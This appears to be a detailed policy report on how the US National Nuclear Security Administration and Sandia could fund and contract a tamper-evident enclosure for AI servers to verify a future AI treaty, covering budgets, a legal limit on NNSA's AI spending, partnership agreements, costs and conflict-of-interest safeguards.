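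The enclosure would start in the research office's range, because nobody has shown that a sealed box can cool modern accelerators and still reveal every opening. By the third year, the team would be testing a prototype in a working data center, which is the kind of work the arms control office does. The project would therefore need to move from the research office to the arms control office.

The research office concentrates on unilateral monitoring, which the United States can do without another country's permission, while the arms control office concentrates on cooperative verification and works directly with foreign partners and the IAEA. The arms control office's verification staff have worked with Britain on warhead monitoring and led on-site verification in Libya in 2004 and North Korea from 2007 to 2009. An enclosure is useful only if the host agrees to install it, so it fits the arms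 control office's work better, but the research office has the larger research budget.

NNSA does not explain in its budget request how program managers invite proposals or choose among them. DOE's general procedure applies, and whether an AI project is approved probably depends on the program's guidance. If the program requests better ways to detect uranium enrichment, reviewers have little basis for approving an enclosure for AI chips, even a well-engineered one.

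Timing is less of a problem. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2023), the study's final report, refers to a typical project life of three years, which is also the length of the enclosure project. If research projects start at an even rate, about a third of Proliferation Detection's money, or nearly $100 million, becomes available for new work each year. The real amount must be smaller because the subprogram also supports field experiments and university groups, but a $4 million project would not have to wait long for an opening.

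A project could realistically start in the enabling capabilities area, with the same kind of general proposal on tamper-evident enclosures that would suit LDRD. The arms control office would need to agree early to pay for the later prototype tests, because NNSA sends Congress its budget request months before the fiscal year begins. If the office waited until the team had finished its laboratory tests, even a project with a promising design could stall for a year or more for lack of funding.

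### A study that Congress had to ask for

The National Academies studied this research because Congress could not get a satisfactory plan from NNSA. Congress requested one in the fiscal 2015 defense authorization act, after a Defense Science Board task force warned that the country was not organized to monitor proliferation. NNSA sent a two-page classified plan and, after a second request, a four-page plan. According to the National Academies, the Government Accountability Office found that both included too little of the detail Congress had requested. NNSA's third plan, in April 2018, was much more detailed but left out future costs and funding needs. In the fiscal 2020 act, Congress told NNSA to commission an outside review.

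Because of the pandemic, the committee gathered the evidence for its 2021 interim report in two months of video meetings and could not assess the intelligence agencies. Six of the 13 members listed in National Academies records had careers at DOE laboratories, and DOE, NNSA's parent department, paid for the study. The committee's calls for steadier funding therefore deserve some skepticism. Its criticism of how the work is organized is more persuasive, since it was aimed at institutions the members knew well.

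The National Academies estimated that in fiscal 2020 NNSA's research office had about $500 million for monitoring and verification research and its arms control office had $40 million, while the State Department's arms control bureau, which leads on treaties, had only $11 million. The National Academies committee found no inappropriate duplication among agencies but found weak planning. It called for a permanent interagency process, advised by an outside board, to plan 10 to 20 years ahead. It also urged NNSA to establish regular communication between its research and arms control offices so that promising technologies would not stall between them.

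In its final report, published in 2023, the National Academies committee concluded more bluntly that the government prioritized monitoring and verification inconsistently and inadequately. It found the research impressive but the research community insular, and it wanted agencies to make more use of commercial technology and outside ideas. An AI verification program would need both more than most nuclear projects do, because the people who understand AI accelerators and data centers work mainly in companies.

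The National Academies described NNSA's arms control research portfolio as "modest" and recommended keeping it as a core program at every readiness level, whatever the international climate. The committee thought future treaties might depend on warhead tags and advanced seals, and that some of the necessary methods were not yet mature. It recommended a test bed where universities, companies and foreign partners could try out warhead verification equipment and skilled attackers could look for weaknesses. It also wanted the operators of inspected facilities to help design the access rules. The enclosure project would need both an attack team and help from data center operators, so a test bed built for warheads could be a useful model.

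NNSA does not seem to have published a point-by-point reply, so its budgets are the best evidence of a response, and that evidence is mixed. The committee wanted NNSA to expand the stewardship program, whose funding rose from $125.0 million in fiscal 2024 to $162.0 million in fiscal 2026. The Pantex test facility resembles the recommended test bed, although NNSA has not described it as open to universities or foreign partners. The Department of Energy planned to complete a major refurbishment there in fiscal 2026 but lists the same goal in its plans for fiscal 2027, which suggests a delay.

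Funding for arms control verification fared less well. The Nuclear Verification line shrank in fiscal 2025, and NNSA requested a further cut for fiscal 2026. Part of the reason was that there were fewer verification exercises, but NNSA said it would spend more on developing safeguards and verification technology. The line has now been merged into a larger one, so outsiders can no longer easily check whether NNSA did so.

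### Verification work after New START

Under New START, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency trained inspectors, escorted Russian visitors and inspected Russian bases, while NNSA's arms control office provided technical help and analyzed compliance. That work lost its legal basis when the treaty expired in February 2026. Much of the practical demand for it had already disappeared, because on-site inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed.

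New START's expiry had little visible effect on the budget. The Department of Energy did not mention the treaty in the request it published two months later, and asked for 1 percent more for Monitoring and Verification. The department still wants to be ready for future agreements, including possible ones with Russia or China. But the same budget line has to pay for helping the IAEA establish what remains of Iran's nuclear program after the US military operations there. That work is more immediate than preparing for a new treaty, since nobody is negotiating one.

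The clearer change is toward monitoring that needs no treaty. Proliferation Detection's fiscal 2027 plans include independent monitoring of foreign warhead stockpiles, from assembly and storage to dismantlement, to support military and intelligence work as well as nonproliferation. Its fiscal 2026 plans did not state this explicitly. NNSA also requested $9.4 million more for Nuclear Detonation Detection to speed up work on detecting secret, low-yield nuclear tests. NNSA does not attribute either change to New START, but a government that no longer receives treaty declarations has reason to want other ways of counting warheads.

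This shift makes it harder to persuade the research office to support the enclosure. Better satellites and sensors cannot replace equipment inside a declared data center, and the agreements that used to create demand for equipment held by a host have lapsed.

There is still a technical case for cooperative tools. New START's inspectors checked missiles and bombers, but a successor that limited every warhead would require new ways to identify and track warheads without revealing designs the host wants to keep secret. Seals that survive long periods in the host's custody would be useful for both warheads and AI servers. NNSA could therefore justify some of the enclosure's engineering as preparation for the next nuclear treaty, but it would have no deadline for the work and no inspectors ready to use the result.

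## The law limiting NNSA's AI money to nuclear missions

An NNSA program manager who wanted the enclosure and had $4 million available would still have to comply with section 4816 of the Atomic Energy Defense Act, which Congress added in December 2025 to limit how NNSA can use its AI money. The section is about 200 words long and does not define its main terms, so competent lawyers could disagree about whether it bars NNSA from funding the enclosure or does not apply to it at all.

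### What the section covers

The text is in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The limit applies to NNSA funds for fiscal 2026 "or any subsequent fiscal year", so it lasts until Congress changes it. It covers funds for:

- research and development of AI technologies;
- programs "to develop or manage the application of such technologies";
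- "associated computing hardware or supporting infrastructure", whether NNSA develops, buys or maintains it.

NNSA may use these funds only to support its "nuclear security missions".

It is unclear whether the law limits only money that Congress or NNSA has set aside for AI, or any NNSA money spent on AI. Under the narrower reading, a nonproliferation manager could pay for AI verification out of a general research budget without triggering the limit. But NNSA could then avoid the limit by never labeling its money as AI money, which Congress is unlikely to have intended. A cautious lawyer would apply the limit to any NNSA money spent on AI, including much of Sandia's LDRD pool, since NNSA programs pay into it.

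The same defense act also moved the Atomic Energy Defense Act into title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces. PolicyRisk's *Appropriate Scoping of Artificial Intelligence Research Within the Administration* shows that the limit is now section 6340 of that title, with the same wording.

### Where the limit came from

The provision came from the Senate Armed Services Committee as section 3118 of the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which the committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, reported on July 15, 2025. The bill does not identify the senator who proposed the limit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, six of the seven subcommittees met in closed session to draft the bill, as did the full committee, which approved it 26–1. The limit became law on December 18.

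The first place to look for the committee's reasons is its report on the bill, Senate Report 119-39. The section's exceptions also refer twice to an "enduring national security artificial intelligence research and development program". Such specific wording suggests that the committee had an actual proposal in mind for a permanent AI program and did not want NNSA's budget to pay for it. The committee also required outside users of NNSA's laboratories to cover "infrastructure or utility costs", presumably because large AI computers use a lot of electricity.

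That proposal may be FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology), but this is a guess because Section 4816 does not name it. Senator Joe Manchin's 2024 *Department of Energy AI Act*, which never became law, would have given the Secretary of Energy 180 days to set up FASST as a centralized AI program for the whole department's missions. The U.S. Congress copy of the bill shows that a committee deleted findings that cited the laboratories' 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers and NNSA's program for maintaining the nuclear stockpile. The Genesis Mission is a less likely candidate because President Trump launched it in November 2025, four months after the committee reported its 2025 bill.

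### AI work that clearly qualifies

NNSA uses AI in its warhead modernization program, according to a Washington Times (2025) report on Senate testimony by David Beck, the nominee to run NNSA's weapons programs. Warhead modernization is clearly a nuclear security mission.

Congress also gave NNSA $115 million for AI in the 2025 tax and spending law. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists the money's purpose as "to accelerate nuclear national security missions through AI". The money would pay the eight-person enclosure team for almost 29 years. But the nuclear purpose is part of the appropriation, and DOE lists the money under weapons activities rather than nonproliferation. NNSA would therefore have trouble spending it on the enclosure even if section 4816 did not exist.

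NNSA's work with the AI company Anthropic is closer to what a verification program would do, because it deals with the risks of commercial AI models. Defense Daily's *NNSA Teams Up With AI Company on Tool* describes a joint project to build a classifier, a tool that can detect when an AI model is giving out nuclear weapons knowledge that someone could misuse. The work clearly qualifies because the danger is nuclear, and the Congressional Research Service lists keeping nuclear expertise away from terrorists and adversaries among NNSA's priorities.

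The classifier would be a good precedent for a narrow AI agreement. If two states promised to stop AI models from helping people build nuclear weapons, NNSA could easily justify paying for ways to check that promise. Most proposed agreements would instead limit or monitor large training runs, for reasons that go well beyond nuclear weapons.

### The argument that an enclosure is not AI research

NNSA could most simply justify funding the enclosure by arguing that the project is not AI research. An enclosure does not learn from data and would reveal tampering just as well if it held a radiation detector.

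Section 4816 does not define AI, but Congress often borrows a definition from the fiscal 2019 defense act. The Senate's fiscal 2027 defense bill (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026) uses it in a section on AI procurement. The definition covers systems that learn from data, act in unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, or do tasks that require human-like perception or thinking, so it would not include a tamper-evident seal.

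The phrase "supporting infrastructure" is a problem for this argument. Racks, power supplies and cooling equipment are infrastructure for AI computing, and an enclosure that carries coolant to accelerators closely resembles them. NNSA could reply that the infrastructure must be "associated" with AI research or an AI program that NNSA itself is running, and that the enclosure team would be running neither. That seems right, though it depends partly on what the team does. The engineers could test cooling with electric heaters that give off as much heat as an accelerator. They would need real servers to practice repairs and attach monitoring devices, but they could buy a few and treat them as test equipment. If they began training models on those servers to see how the monitoring devices performed, the project would be harder to distinguish from AI research.

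NNSA might be able to fund the enclosure on the grounds that it is only a box, but it could not fund the rest of a full verification program that way. Someone would also have to develop software that can tell from a chip's records whether the chip helped train a large model. That work would need AI researchers and would probably use AI.

The argument also would not remove the separate requirement that nonproliferation money go to nuclear work, so the proposal would still need to include a nuclear use for the enclosure.

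### The argument that AI verification is nuclear security

If NNSA's lawyers decided the project was AI research, they would have to ask whether it supported a nuclear security mission. The agency's missions, listed in section 3211 of the National Nuclear Security Administration Act, include promoting nonproliferation and reducing the global danger from weapons of mass destruction.

AI could plausibly increase that danger. Better AI might help one country find another's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or break into the networks that control them. A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate might keep its forces on higher alert or strike early in a crisis. An agreement that slowed the development of such AI could make nuclear war less likely, but only if each side could check that the other was complying. NNSA already develops equipment for that kind of checking.

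This reasoning justifies too much. A trade war or a dispute over fishing rights could also make war between nuclear powers more likely, but nobody thinks NNSA should pay to prevent those. If an indirect effect on nuclear risk were enough, section 4816 would exclude very little AI research.

The argument would be stronger if an intelligence assessment found that a particular AI capability threatened US nuclear forces, or if the White House directed NNSA to prepare for an agreement limiting that capability. Its strength would also depend on what the agreement limited. NNSA could make a good case for verifying limits on AI that tracks submarines, but a weak one for verifying a general limit on the size of training runs.

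### The argument that Congress sent this work elsewhere

The best argument against NNSA funding comes from comparing the limit with its exceptions. The limit refers to "nuclear security" missions, but the exceptions refer to "national security" AI programs, which Congress expected other agencies or other parts of DOE to run. Congress evidently thought some AI work was important to national security without being nuclear security, and verifying an agreement on AI training fits that description well.

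NNSA could not safely rely on its full list of statutory missions. The last item in section 3211 is supporting US leadership in science and technology, which could justify almost any AI research. If "nuclear security missions" included that item, the limit would have almost no effect, and lawyers try to avoid interpretations that make a law pointless. Congress has also referred to the whole list explicitly elsewhere. A provision on commuter transport for laboratory staff, which the U.S. Senate bill moved into title 10 along with the rest of the Atomic Energy Defense Act, refers to NNSA's mission "under section 3211". Section 4816 has no such reference, which suggests that Congress did not mean to include the whole list there.

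For a full AI verification program, this argument is more convincing than the claim that AI verification is nuclear security. It is a much weaker objection to the enclosure alone, because it matters only if the enclosure counts as AI work. NNSA could probably fund a prototype enclosure with a real nuclear use, but it should not expect the same legal theory to support an AI verification program.

### Who would decide

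The program manager would normally ask NNSA's general counsel whether section 4816 prohibits the expense. The Secretary of Energy could involve DOE's own lawyers, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel could settle a dispute within the executive branch. A member of Congress could also put the question to the Government Accountability Office.

Courts would probably never hear the case, since few people could show that a small research project had harmed them. The first opinion from an NNSA lawyer might therefore be the last. That lawyer has more reason to refuse than to approve, because a refusal would attract little attention, while approval could annoy the armed services committees, which wrote the limit. A sensible manager would find out informally whether committee staff objected to the enclosure before asking for a formal opinion.

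### Who else could pay

The exceptions are rules for interpreting the limit and do not create or fund an AI program. Under them, other parts of DOE and other federal agencies may set up their own national security AI programs. NNSA's laboratories and weapons plants may support such a program if the customer is "an entity that is not a component of the Department of Energy" and pays the full cost, and if the work does not interfere with the site's nuclear mission.

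The table shows how the exceptions would apply to possible sponsors.

| Sponsor | May it run a national security AI program? | Does the exception protect its payments to an NNSA laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | Yes | Yes |
| Defense Department | Yes | Yes |
| DOE's Office of Science | Yes | No, because it is part of DOE |
| Private foundation or company | Section 4816 does not restrict it | Probably, if the work counts as a national security program |

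The State Department could use Sandia whether or not the enclosure counts as AI research. Section 4816 does not apply unless it does, and even then the exception should cover it. The main uncertainty is whether a single three-year project would qualify as "enduring". The department could reduce that risk by presenting the enclosure as the first project in a continuing verification program.

NNSA would also have to be satisfied that the work would not interfere with Sandia's nuclear mission. Eight people are a tiny part of Sandia's staff, but two of them would be specialists in seals, whom nuclear programs may also need. The project plan should explain who would cover the specialists' other work.

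The Office of Science could run a national security AI program, but the exception, which covers only customers outside DOE, would not protect its payments to Sandia, a DOE laboratory. Those payments might still be legal. Section 4816 limits NNSA's money, and the Office of Science has a separate appropriation, so its lawyers could argue that the limit never applied to these payments. But a cautious lawyer would assume that Congress left out customers inside DOE deliberately. Congress may have worried that a Secretary of Energy, who oversees both budgets, would make NNSA pay for a department-wide AI program.

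The Office of Science could avoid the problem by using a laboratory outside NNSA. Oak Ridge has experience with verification and would be the obvious choice, though the project would lose easy access to Sandia's specialists in seals.

A private funder probably fits the exception as well. Congress wrote "Federal agency" when describing who could set up a program but used the broader word "entity" for the laboratories' customers, and a foundation or an AI company is an entity outside DOE. It is less clear that a private funder's project would be a "national security" program, because private organizations do not usually decide what national security requires. A letter from the State Department or the Pentagon saying that the government needed the enclosure would help. A foreign funder such as Britain's ARIA would need that letter even more, since "national security" presumably means the security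 of the United States.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bills

Neither chamber's early text for the fiscal 2027 defense act would change the limit. The nuclear provisions in the bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee reported in June 2026 would amend several neighboring sections of title 10 but not section 6340. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains the strategic forces subcommittee's proposals from May, which would make technical corrections to 11 sections of the relocated nuclear law but not to section 6340. Negotiators can add provisions late, so the final act could still change the limit.

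The House subcommittee also proposed letting NNSA use "other transactions", agreements exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules. These could make it easier for NNSA to work with a chip maker on the enclosure, but would not widen the purposes for which NNSA can spend AI money.

The Senate committee's main AI provisions cover the Defense Department, including its use of autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. One section of the bill, on prototyping secure AI data centers, could matter for the enclosure because, if it became law, it might give the Pentagon its own reason to buy tamper-evident hardware. Section 4816 would let the Pentagon pay Sandia to develop some.

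A separate House bill would direct NNSA to run an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program", according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026). Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced it on July 27, and it went to the House science committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9965*, 2026). Judging by its name, the program would resemble the Anthropic project more than treaty verification, so it would probably have satisfied section 4816 even without the bill. But if a law assigned the work to NNSA, the agency's lawyers wouldn't have to decide whether it was a nuclear security mission, and Congress could pass a similar law for AI treaty verification.

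## Work paid for by outside sponsors

A sponsor outside DOE could pay Sandia for the enclosure without using money from NNSA's research budget, and section 4816 has an exception for outside customers that cover the full cost. The sponsor would still need DOE's approval, because a DOE contracting officer has to place the work on the laboratory's contract.

Outside sponsors paid the three NNSA laboratories roughly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to an estimate based on DOE's LDRD figures. The laboratories charged LDRD on about $11.9 billion of costs that year, and the estimate assumes that outside customers covered about a sixth of those costs, as they did across all 17 laboratories. The real figure may well be higher, since Sandia has long done an unusually large amount of outside work. Most of the money comes from other federal agencies, above all the Defense Department. The enclosure,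 at $4 million a year, would be about 0.2 percent of the estimated $2 billion.

### The agreements a sponsor can use

The Department of Energy (DOE) rewrote most of the rules on August 5, 2026. One order used to cover every Strategic Partnership Project (SPP). Now DOE's *Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), Order 481.2A, covers work for other federal agencies, and its *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), Order 481.1F, covers work for companies, foundations and foreign governments. On the same day, DOE replaced its rules for cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), in which a laboratory and a partner pool resources, with *DOE Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (2026), Order 483.1C. Sandia's contract may still contain the older versions, so a sponsor should ask which ones apply.

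Under the fourth option, an Agreement for Commercializing Technology (ACT), the company that operates the laboratory signs the agreement in its private capacity. It takes on financial risk and in return may charge more than cost. The rules are in *Agreements for commercializing technology* (2024), a standard clause that only some laboratory contracts contain.

| Agreement | Who pays | Who approves | Who gets the results | Deadline for approval |
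|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal SPP | Another federal agency | DOE contracting officer | The operator can normally own inventions, and the government can use them | None |
| Non-federal SPP | A company, foundation or foreign government | DOE contracting officer, with extra reviews for foreign sponsors | The sponsor can normally own inventions | None |
| CRADA | The partner contributes money, staff or equipment, and DOE may fund the laboratory's share | DOE contracting officer | The partner gets an option on the laboratory's inventions, and the government can use them | None |
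| ACT | The operator pays DOE in advance and collects from its client | DOE contracting officer | The parties negotiate, and the government reserves some rights | Target of 10 business days |

The ACT target is only a promise of "reasonable best efforts", and the 10 days start when the operator submits a complete proposal. But the contracting officer also tries to decide within three business days whether the work fits the laboratory's contract. If it does, the operator can start at its own risk before full approval. A laboratory can ask for a similar early start on a CRADA, but there is no deadline for the answer.

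A "master scope of work" is the best way to save time on SPPs and CRADAs. The contracting officer approves a category of work in advance, and the operator decides in writing whether a new project falls within it. If it does, the contracting officer still has to add the money to the contract but doesn't review the project separately. Sandia could propose a category such as tamper-evident hardware for computing equipment.

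The enclosure might only partly qualify for a master scope, because classified work, or work that needs classification guidance, can use one only with specific approval from a federal security official. Any foreign engagement must also pass a separate review first. The mechanical design could probably be approved quickly, while the attack tests would take longer. A design project under an existing master scope could plausibly start within weeks. A first agreement covering everything is more likely to take months, although DOE's orders give no figures to check that against.

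### The tests an SPP must pass

For a federal sponsor, the contracting officer must certify in writing that the work:

- is consistent with or complementary to the missions of DOE and the laboratory;
- will not harm DOE programs at the laboratory;
- will not put the laboratory in direct competition with private firms in the United States;
- will not create a "detrimental future burden" on DOE's resources.

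The Department of Energy does not let a contractor make this certification. Its order for non-federal sponsors includes the first three tests but not the fourth, on future burden, while the ACT clause includes all four. A sensible contracting officer would probably ask a foundation about future costs anyway.

The enclosure should pass the mission test because seals for arms control are already part of Sandia's work and the contracting officer has some discretion over what counts as "complementary". The main risk to DOE programs is the loss of the two seal specialists' time. NNSA also approves an annual level of outside work for each site. If Sandia were close to its approved level, even a small project might have to wait for an increase.

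Competition is a problem because foundations and research agencies often choose whom to fund by publishing a call for proposals. The Department of Energy lets a laboratory respond only if the call is a general research announcement, with merit review and no head-to-head competition, and is not "focused on a specific system or hardware solution". A call for tamper-evident enclosures for AI servers would fail that last condition. The funder could instead ask a general question, such as how to detect tampering with computers in someone else's custody, or skip the call and negotiate with Sandia directly.

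The future-burden test would require the sponsor to consider the fourth year. The agreement can settle who removes the test servers, but it is harder to say who would fix the design if an attacker found a weakness after two governments had installed thousands of copies. A contracting officer could reasonably refuse to let that become Sandia's job by default. The agreement should state that NNSA has no duty to support deployed enclosures, and a federal sponsor should name the office that would support them.

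### What a sponsor pays

The Department of Energy (DOE) charges outside customers the full cost of work done for them. Its *Pricing of Departmental Materials and Services* (2026) defines full cost as direct costs, a share of overhead (including Laboratory Directed Research and Development, or LDRD) and a federal administrative charge. The administrative charge, which covers DOE's own administration, depreciation and interest, is 1 percent of the other costs for money obligated since October 1, 2025.

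The law allows a charge of up to 3 percent, as the Department of Energy (2026) noted when it proposed new pricing rules in February. Customers used to pay the maximum, according to the department's *DOE Policies on Accepting OFA Funds FY2011*.

Some customers don't pay the charge at all, including the Department of Homeland Security and domestic nonprofits, universities and small businesses. A US foundation would therefore pay slightly less than the Pentagon for the same enclosure. The assumed rate of $500,000 per person-year already includes overhead and LDRD, so the three-year costs would be:

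| Sponsor and agreement | Laboratory's costs | Administrative charge | Operator's margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US foundation, SPP | $12.00 million | None | None | $12.00 million |
| Federal agency, SPP | $12.00 million | $0.12 million | None | $12.12 million |
| Large company, SPP | $12.00 million | $0.12 million | None | $12.12 million |
| US foundation, ACT | $12.00 million | $0.12 million | $0.60 million | $12.72 million |

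The ACT row assumes a 5 percent margin for illustration, since the operator negotiates its margin with each client. The foundation would also lose its exemption from the administrative charge, because DOE treats the operator as the sponsor of ACT work. None of these differences is large enough to decide which agreement to use, and uncertainty about the cost per person matters far more.

Advance payment is a more practical difficulty. The Department of Energy (DOE) may not use its own appropriations, or another customer's money, to cover a sponsor's bills. Its *Reimbursable Work and Processing Interagency Agreement*, a financial handbook chapter updated in October 2026, therefore requires most non-federal sponsors of longer projects to pay before work begins. The advance must cover the first billing cycle, usually 30 days, plus another 60 days, which is about $1 million for the enclosure.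 DOE's local finance officer can approve a smaller advance, or ask for more to cover the cost of ending the project early. Federal agencies usually pay after the laboratory has done the work.

### If a foundation paid

Suppose a US foundation that funds AI safety research offers Sandia $12 million. A non-federal SPP would suit the foundation best, because it would avoid both the administrative charge and the operator's margin. The work would not need a line in a federal budget. The foundation and Sandia would agree on a statement of work, the contracting officer would review it, and the foundation would send its first $1 million.

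Liability would probably cause the first delay. Sandia's operator must normally require a private sponsor to indemnify the operator and the government against general and product liability claims. An enclosure that blocked the cooling of a rack of accelerators could destroy equipment worth millions of dollars, and a foundation's board may not want to cover that risk. The operator can negotiate different terms, taking into account whether the work is non-commercial and in the public domain. A published design for treaty inspectors fits that description well, so the foundation should commit to publication at the start, even though an SPP would normally let it own the inventions.

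The foundation should also get a federal agency's letter of support early, to help the project qualify for section 4816's exception.

A gap in funding could stop the work after it starts. Many foundations approve grants a year at a time, and the laboratory has to stop when the advance runs out. The Department of Energy lets an operator use its own corporate money to continue a project for a limited time, but only if the sponsor gives assurance of funding by a specific time and the operator accepts the risk of not getting it. Honeywell's subsidiary has no obvious reason to take that risk for a sponsor it doesn't know.

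The attack tests are the hardest problem, because the foundation may never see the results it paid for if reviewers classify them. Two of the eight team members would spend all their time trying to break in, which would cost $3 million over three years. The foundation would do better to let a federal agency pay for that work, which would cost the agency $3.03 million with the administrative charge. The foundation could then pay the other $9 million for the design, the cooling tests and a public report.

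A foreign funder such as Britain's ARIA would need further approvals. If the project used technology developed by a DOE program office, that office would have to agree to its use for a foreign sponsor, and the counterintelligence office has its own procedures. A foreign nonprofit would also pay the 1 percent charge, because only domestic nonprofits are exempt.

If China wanted to share the cost of an enclosure that it would also rely on, the project would face a separate review for "Countries of Risk". DOE's local office would check whether the subject is on a list of restricted technologies. If it is, the project could go ahead only with an exemption from an under secretary. This requirement would be reasonable for most research, but a treaty program might need the exemption because its purpose is to work with a rival.

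### If another federal agency paid

The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency is a plausible federal customer, since its staff have carried out arms control inspections. It would probably order work under the Economy Act of 1932, which lets one agency order work from another when a company could not do it as conveniently or cheaply. But the Economy Act applies only where no more specific law does, and the Department of Energy (DOE) does most research for other agencies under the Atomic Energy Act. DOE can accept an order that cites the wrong law, but DOE's own authority still governs the work.

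A project can lose its money if the customer's accountants apply the wrong law to the order. Under the Economy Act, DOE must commit the customer's funds before the customer's appropriation expires, and the customer must take back whatever is left. Suppose the Pentagon sends an order in September and DOE adds the money to Sandia's contract in October, after the new fiscal year has begun. If the Pentagon's accountants believe the Economy Act applies, they might cancel the funds. DOE tells its staff to write the correct legal authority on the order and to talk to the customer when an agreement crosses the end of a fiscal year.

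The paperwork has two parts, a form with general terms and an order for the specific work. Only the laboratory's contracting officer can accept the order, so a DOE program office in Washington should not do so. The Pentagon must also confirm in writing that the arrangement complies with the relevant law and competition rules, and that, to the best of its knowledge, the work would not put Sandia in direct competition with private firms.

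Pentagon research money is normally available for two years, so a three-year enclosure project would also need more than one appropriation. DOE recommends that customers fund the current year's work plus the first three months of the next. For a project starting in October, that means about $5 million at the outset, followed by a new request each year. A change of priorities at the Pentagon could end the project halfway, and NNSA could not use its own money to finish it.

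This version is more likely to stall at the agency than in DOE's review. The agency would first need an official who wanted the enclosure enough to rank it above existing work, and money it could lawfully spend on it. If the agency did want the project, it could avoid several of the foundation's problems. It would not have to pay in advance or provide an indemnity, its national security purpose would be easier to show, and its staff could read classified attack results.

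Under the Foreign Assistance Act, the State Department can also transfer part of an appropriation to DOE, which then chooses the laboratory and the deliverables and issues an ordinary work authorization. DOE prefers this arrangement when one of its offices is coordinating several laboratories, as a larger verification program might require. But DOE treats transferred money as its own when it spends it, so a cautious lawyer could conclude that DOE was now the customer and that section 4816's exception no longer applied. For a single project at Sandia, an SPP looks safer.

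### A company as a partner

A chip maker or cloud company could use a CRADA to contribute the knowledge of data centers that Sandia lacks. It could lend engineers and donate servers for the team to break open. The administrative charge doesn't apply to in-kind contributions. The laboratory may not pay its partner, so a company that wanted payment for its engineers would need a different contract.

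The outside partner pays for only part of a CRADA. If a company provides servers and Sandia pays its own staff, the money for the staff has to come from DOE. If it comes from NNSA, the project would again have to satisfy section 4816 and fit the nuclear purpose of the budget. A company can avoid this by also paying the laboratory's costs, but then it is paying for most of a project whose inventions it may not fully control.

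Some of the standard terms suit commercial products better than treaty equipment:

- The partner can choose an exclusive license to the laboratory's inventions in an agreed field. If that field included AI servers, one American company could control who made the enclosure.
- The Department of Energy can protect information from the project for up to 30 years if the parties show that commercialization requires it. A rival state is unlikely to trust a box whose design is secret for that long.
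- A US competitiveness provision generally requires substantial manufacturing in the United States. The rival may want to build its own copies so that it knows what is inside them.

The parties can negotiate these points. They could exclude treaty verification from the exclusive license and agree not to ask for extended secrecy. Changing the competitiveness provision needs approval from the contracting officer, the program funding the work and DOE's patent lawyers. Raising this would be much easier before signing than after a company had spent two years on the design.

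An ACT would give the company more certainty. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) compared the agreements when SPPs were still called Work for Others, and found that an operator could promise a schedule or a level of performance under an ACT, while the other agreements offered no guarantee. That could be useful for a short, well-defined job, such as testing an existing server cabinet against a list of attacks. It is less useful for the full enclosure, because nobody knows whether the design will work and the operator would charge for taking that risk. An ACT must also carry a prominent notice that the US government is not a party and gives no warranty, so diplomats would struggle to present the result to a rival as an American government design.

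### Why AI companies' existing partnerships moved quickly

AI companies already work with the NNSA laboratories. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that its reasoning models would run on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from all three laboratories use. Later that year, Livermore offered Anthropic's Claude to its whole staff. These arrangements are some evidence that the laboratories can bring in an AI company without years of negotiation.

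They are weaker evidence about the enclosure, because the laboratories were using the companies' products for DOE's own work, and DOE can move quickly when it is the customer. No outside customer was asking for Sandia's staff, so nobody had to certify that a sponsor's project would not harm DOE's programs. The Department of Energy's *Other Transaction Agreement for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), a sample agreement for Genesis Mission awards, also covers work that DOE wants.

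Sandia is still signing agreements with private firms, including one with the company Elemental Nuclear in August 2026. But the signing date doesn't show how long approval took, and work with a nuclear company fits Sandia's mission more clearly than a project on AI treaties would.

The best precedent may be NNSA's classifier project with Anthropic. The company had access and expertise that the government lacked, and its nuclear mission gave NNSA a reason to take part. An enclosure project could divide the work in the same way, with a company supplying servers and a government sponsor deciding what the enclosure must withstand.

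### When AI companies pay to test their own monitors

An AI company that paid for the enclosure would be funding a test of equipment meant to monitor its own data centers. It could get a convenient result without falsifying anything. It could write a statement of work that required thorough testing of the doors but omitted the coolant lines. It could mark embarrassing findings as proprietary. Since sponsors usually pay for long projects in installments, it could also stop paying before the attackers had finished.

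DOE requires an operator that wants to use ACTs to have an approved plan for managing conflicts of interest, but the plan mainly covers the operator's own financial stake. DOE also bars the operator from giving ACT work priority over DOE work. The SPP criteria protect DOE's mission and private competitors, but none of them addresses whether the sponsor would benefit from a weak test.

Other rules help a little. The government can use inventions from a CRADA, and the laboratory must send a final technical report to DOE's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. Outsiders still may not see the results, because the report can contain protected information. In a federal SPP, the laboratory's operator chooses any subcontractors, so a sponsoring agency could not pick a friendly red team. The order for non-federal sponsors has no such rule.

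Money can also reach a laboratory indirectly. The Department of Energy bases exemptions from its administrative charge on the primary customer, "regardless of funding source". An AI company could therefore fund a nonprofit, which could hire Sandia and be exempt from the charge. This may be a good way to keep the company away from the research, but only if the agreement discloses where the money came from. An ACT proposal must identify the source of funds, but the non-federal SPP order doesn't clearly require this when the original donor is a private company. The contracting officer should therefore ask about the source.

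The agreement would have to include the missing safeguards. A company could pay for design work and contribute servers, while a federal agency paid the $3 million for attack tests under a separate SPP. If the company had to fund those tests too, it should pay in full in advance so that it could not stop them. The laboratory should choose the attacks and send the full results to the government whether or not the sponsor likes them. The company could still correct factual errors and ask the laboratory to remove trade secrets from the public version.

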